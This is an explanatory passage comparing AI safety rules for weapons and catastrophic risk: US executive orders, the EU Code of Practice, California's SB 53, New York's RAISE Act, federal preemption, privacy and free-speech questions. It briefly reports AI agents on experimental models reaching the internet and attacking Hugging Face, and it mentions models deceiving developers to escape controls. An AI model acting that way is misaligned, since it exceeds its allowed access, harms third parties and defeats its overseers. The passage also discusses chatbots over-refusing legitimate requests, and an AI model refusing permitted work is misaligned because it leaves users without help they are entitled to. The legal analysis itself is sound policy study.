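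The lower threshold would have covered the DNA model Evo 2. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, which for Evo 2 is one letter of DNA. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters, so the estimate comes to roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about 20 times the biological threshold and a fiftieth of the general one. But President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before Evo 2 came out that February.

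In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that addresses a similar concern but imposes weaker duties. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", and developers can choose to give the government access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight without licensing or compulsory approval.

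### The EU Code of Practice

The EU code lists four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The weapons entry covers help that lets more people attempt an attack and help that makes an attack worse, so it includes help to experts as well as novices. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The EU's AI Act, the binding law behind the code, presumes that a model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general American threshold.

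The code also imposes the strictest duty of the four. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They set these levels themselves but must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

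### Expert-level assistance in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases its test on the quality of the help, whereas the executive order based its test on the help's effect on non-experts. The two tests can give different results for the same model. A model that patiently explains basic techniques could lower the barrier for beginners without giving expert-level help, and a model can also give expert-level answers that beginners cannot use. Leading models of 2025 outscored most virologists on written questions, but few novices who used such models completed the laboratory tasks in that year's trial. California's definition partly accounts for this by also requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage.

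SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not forbid the release of a model that crosses a capability threshold.

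The law's main effect is to make companies keep promises that used to be voluntary. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. The company still writes the framework, and vague promises are harder to break. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million.

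*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Companies know most about their models, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and gives the state some means of checking. This evidence could itself be dangerous, so the law allows companies to remove passages from published documents to protect public safety. They must explain the removals where they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

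### A hack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

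This is unsurprising given how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the risk involves more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

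The same gap could affect the reporting of weapons cases. Suppose a chatbot guides someone through most of the work on a biological weapon, and the police arrest them before anyone is hurt. SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report the case, even though few events would give the state better evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

The Attorney General turned to other laws. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and announced a lawsuit in November (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies.

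OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed two laws on independent auditing, one of which will bar unregistered auditors starting in 2029. A software trade association objected that the laws would add to a patchwork of standards (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*).

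### New York and the threat of federal override

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If another person, such as a malicious user, caused the harm, the developer would have been responsible only when its own conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented them.

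Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release and brought the definitions close to California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

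Federal law could override all three. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

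Two draft bills in Congress would preempt state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law, so SB 53 still applies.

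### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion affects which risks a company must test for and report, but it does not make any answer legal or illegal.

The exclusion works much like the baseline in an uplift trial. Other foundation models do not count as sources, so a developer cannot defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. But if someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website might later count as a public source.

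The exclusion clearly applies if a user asks how a certain poison affects the body and a chatbot repeats a page from a pharmacology textbook, even if the user means to poison someone. The case is less clear if a user asks for a way to poison a crowd. The chatbot might take public facts from a dozen papers, catalogues and forum posts, put them in order and point out the likely mistakes, producing a plan that nobody has published.

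The exclusion for public information probably does not cover the plan. The law refers to "a source" and to the form of the information, which suggests that the whole answer should be compared with something a person could find elsewhere. A company's lawyer could reply that the exclusion is about information, and that each piece of it was public. The exclusion would also be harder to rule out if a published review already contained most of the steps in order. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the plan would count only if it gave expert-level assistance and carried a real risk of contributing to mass harm.

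SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also excluded public information, but only if "an ordinary person" could reasonably get it elsewhere. SB 53 has no such condition, so a forgotten technical report may count as accessible even if a novice would never find it. OpenAI's testers, however, thought GPT-4's main danger was making such sources easy to find and understand.

The law departs most clearly from Bostrom in SB 53's exclusion for public information. His concept of attention hazard covers public facts that become dangerous when someone points them out. A chatbot that finds the one useful page among thousands has helped an attacker, but SB 53 still treats that page as public information. The executive order and the EU code have no such exclusion, so both could cover a model that lowers the barrier to an attack merely by finding and explaining published work.

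California's exclusion is defensible in a statute, because a law based on attention hazard could cover encyclopedias, librarians and news reports about terrorism. It would be a poor guide for designing a chatbot's safeguards, however, because a company that ignored every risk from public information would overlook one of the main ways a model can help a beginner.

### Privacy without a death toll

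A chatbot that reveals one person's address falls outside all of these weapons definitions. Executive Order 14110 dealt with privacy under a separate principle, which warned that AI makes it easier to "extract, re-identify, link, infer, and act on" sensitive information. That wording covers both the leaks and the inferences in DeepMind's taxonomy. The order directed federal agencies to protect privacy but gave people whose information was exposed no new right to sue.

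Data protection law gives individuals rights. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to disclose, correct or delete their data, complain to a regulator and claim compensation for distress. California residents can also ask businesses to delete their personal information, and under the state's privacy law, since 2025, that information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. None of these rights depends on showing that 50 people were hurt. SB 53, by contrast, gives the victims of a weapons attack no right to sue for a breach of its safety rules.

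California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information, and SB 53 makes a similar exclusion for information about weapons. The GDPR has no such general exclusion, so a person can object to a chatbot repeating an address that was once on a public web page. The GDPR's approach fits Carlini and colleagues' view that publishing a fact in one setting does not make it fair to repeat it in every other setting.

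### Free speech

In the United States, the main legal objection to restricting what models can say is the First Amendment, which protects much true but dangerous information and gives readers some right to receive it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The same argument is weaker for model weights, because people cannot read billions of numbers to understand an idea.

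American courts have seldom had to decide when the government may suppress technical information about weapons. A judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Laws about human speakers usually depend on what the speaker knows or intends. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers rarely knows what they intend, so critics can argue that new rules would punish speech that would be lawful from a person.

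One reply is that a chatbot's output may not be speech in the constitutional sense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat it as speech at that early stage of the case. Relying on this argument is risky because people use chatbots to write and learn, and a government free to censor the answers would have great power over both.

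A stronger reply is that SB 53 requires companies to describe their tests and safeguards, and punishes misleading statements and broken commitments, but does not ban any answer a model might give. Compulsory disclosure can also violate the First Amendment, however. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. SB 53 has a better chance of surviving a similar challenge because a report on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is more factual than an opinion about hate speech.

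Disclosure rules may still affect which questions chatbots answer. A company that fears a lawsuit can make its chatbot refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and the users who lose legitimate answers have little power to object. Anthropic greatly reduced its blocking of biology requests in 2026, which suggests that developers already refuse too much without a legal ban. Regulators could reduce the pressure to refuse by requiring companies to measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

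### Open research

Researchers who publish model weights object that they cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so a duty to keep its risk acceptable could amount to a ban on publishing. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because they feared it would discourage open models. Independent scientists need such models to check companies' claims and to study how safeguards work inside a model.

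SB 53 avoids much of this objection. Its heaviest duties do not apply to universities or small companies, and a large developer may publish the weights of a dangerous model if it follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures. The drawback is that the law may not stop an irreversible release. The objection is stronger against the EU code, whose signatories must judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. Supporters of that rule can reply that openness does not justify an unacceptable risk of mass death, especially when researchers could study the model under controlled access.

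Lawmakers can also regulate materials, which raises fewer problems for speech and research. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). These checks could stop an attacker wherever the plan came from, without restricting textbooks or chatbots. But they don't address chemical weapons or people who already have a pathogen.
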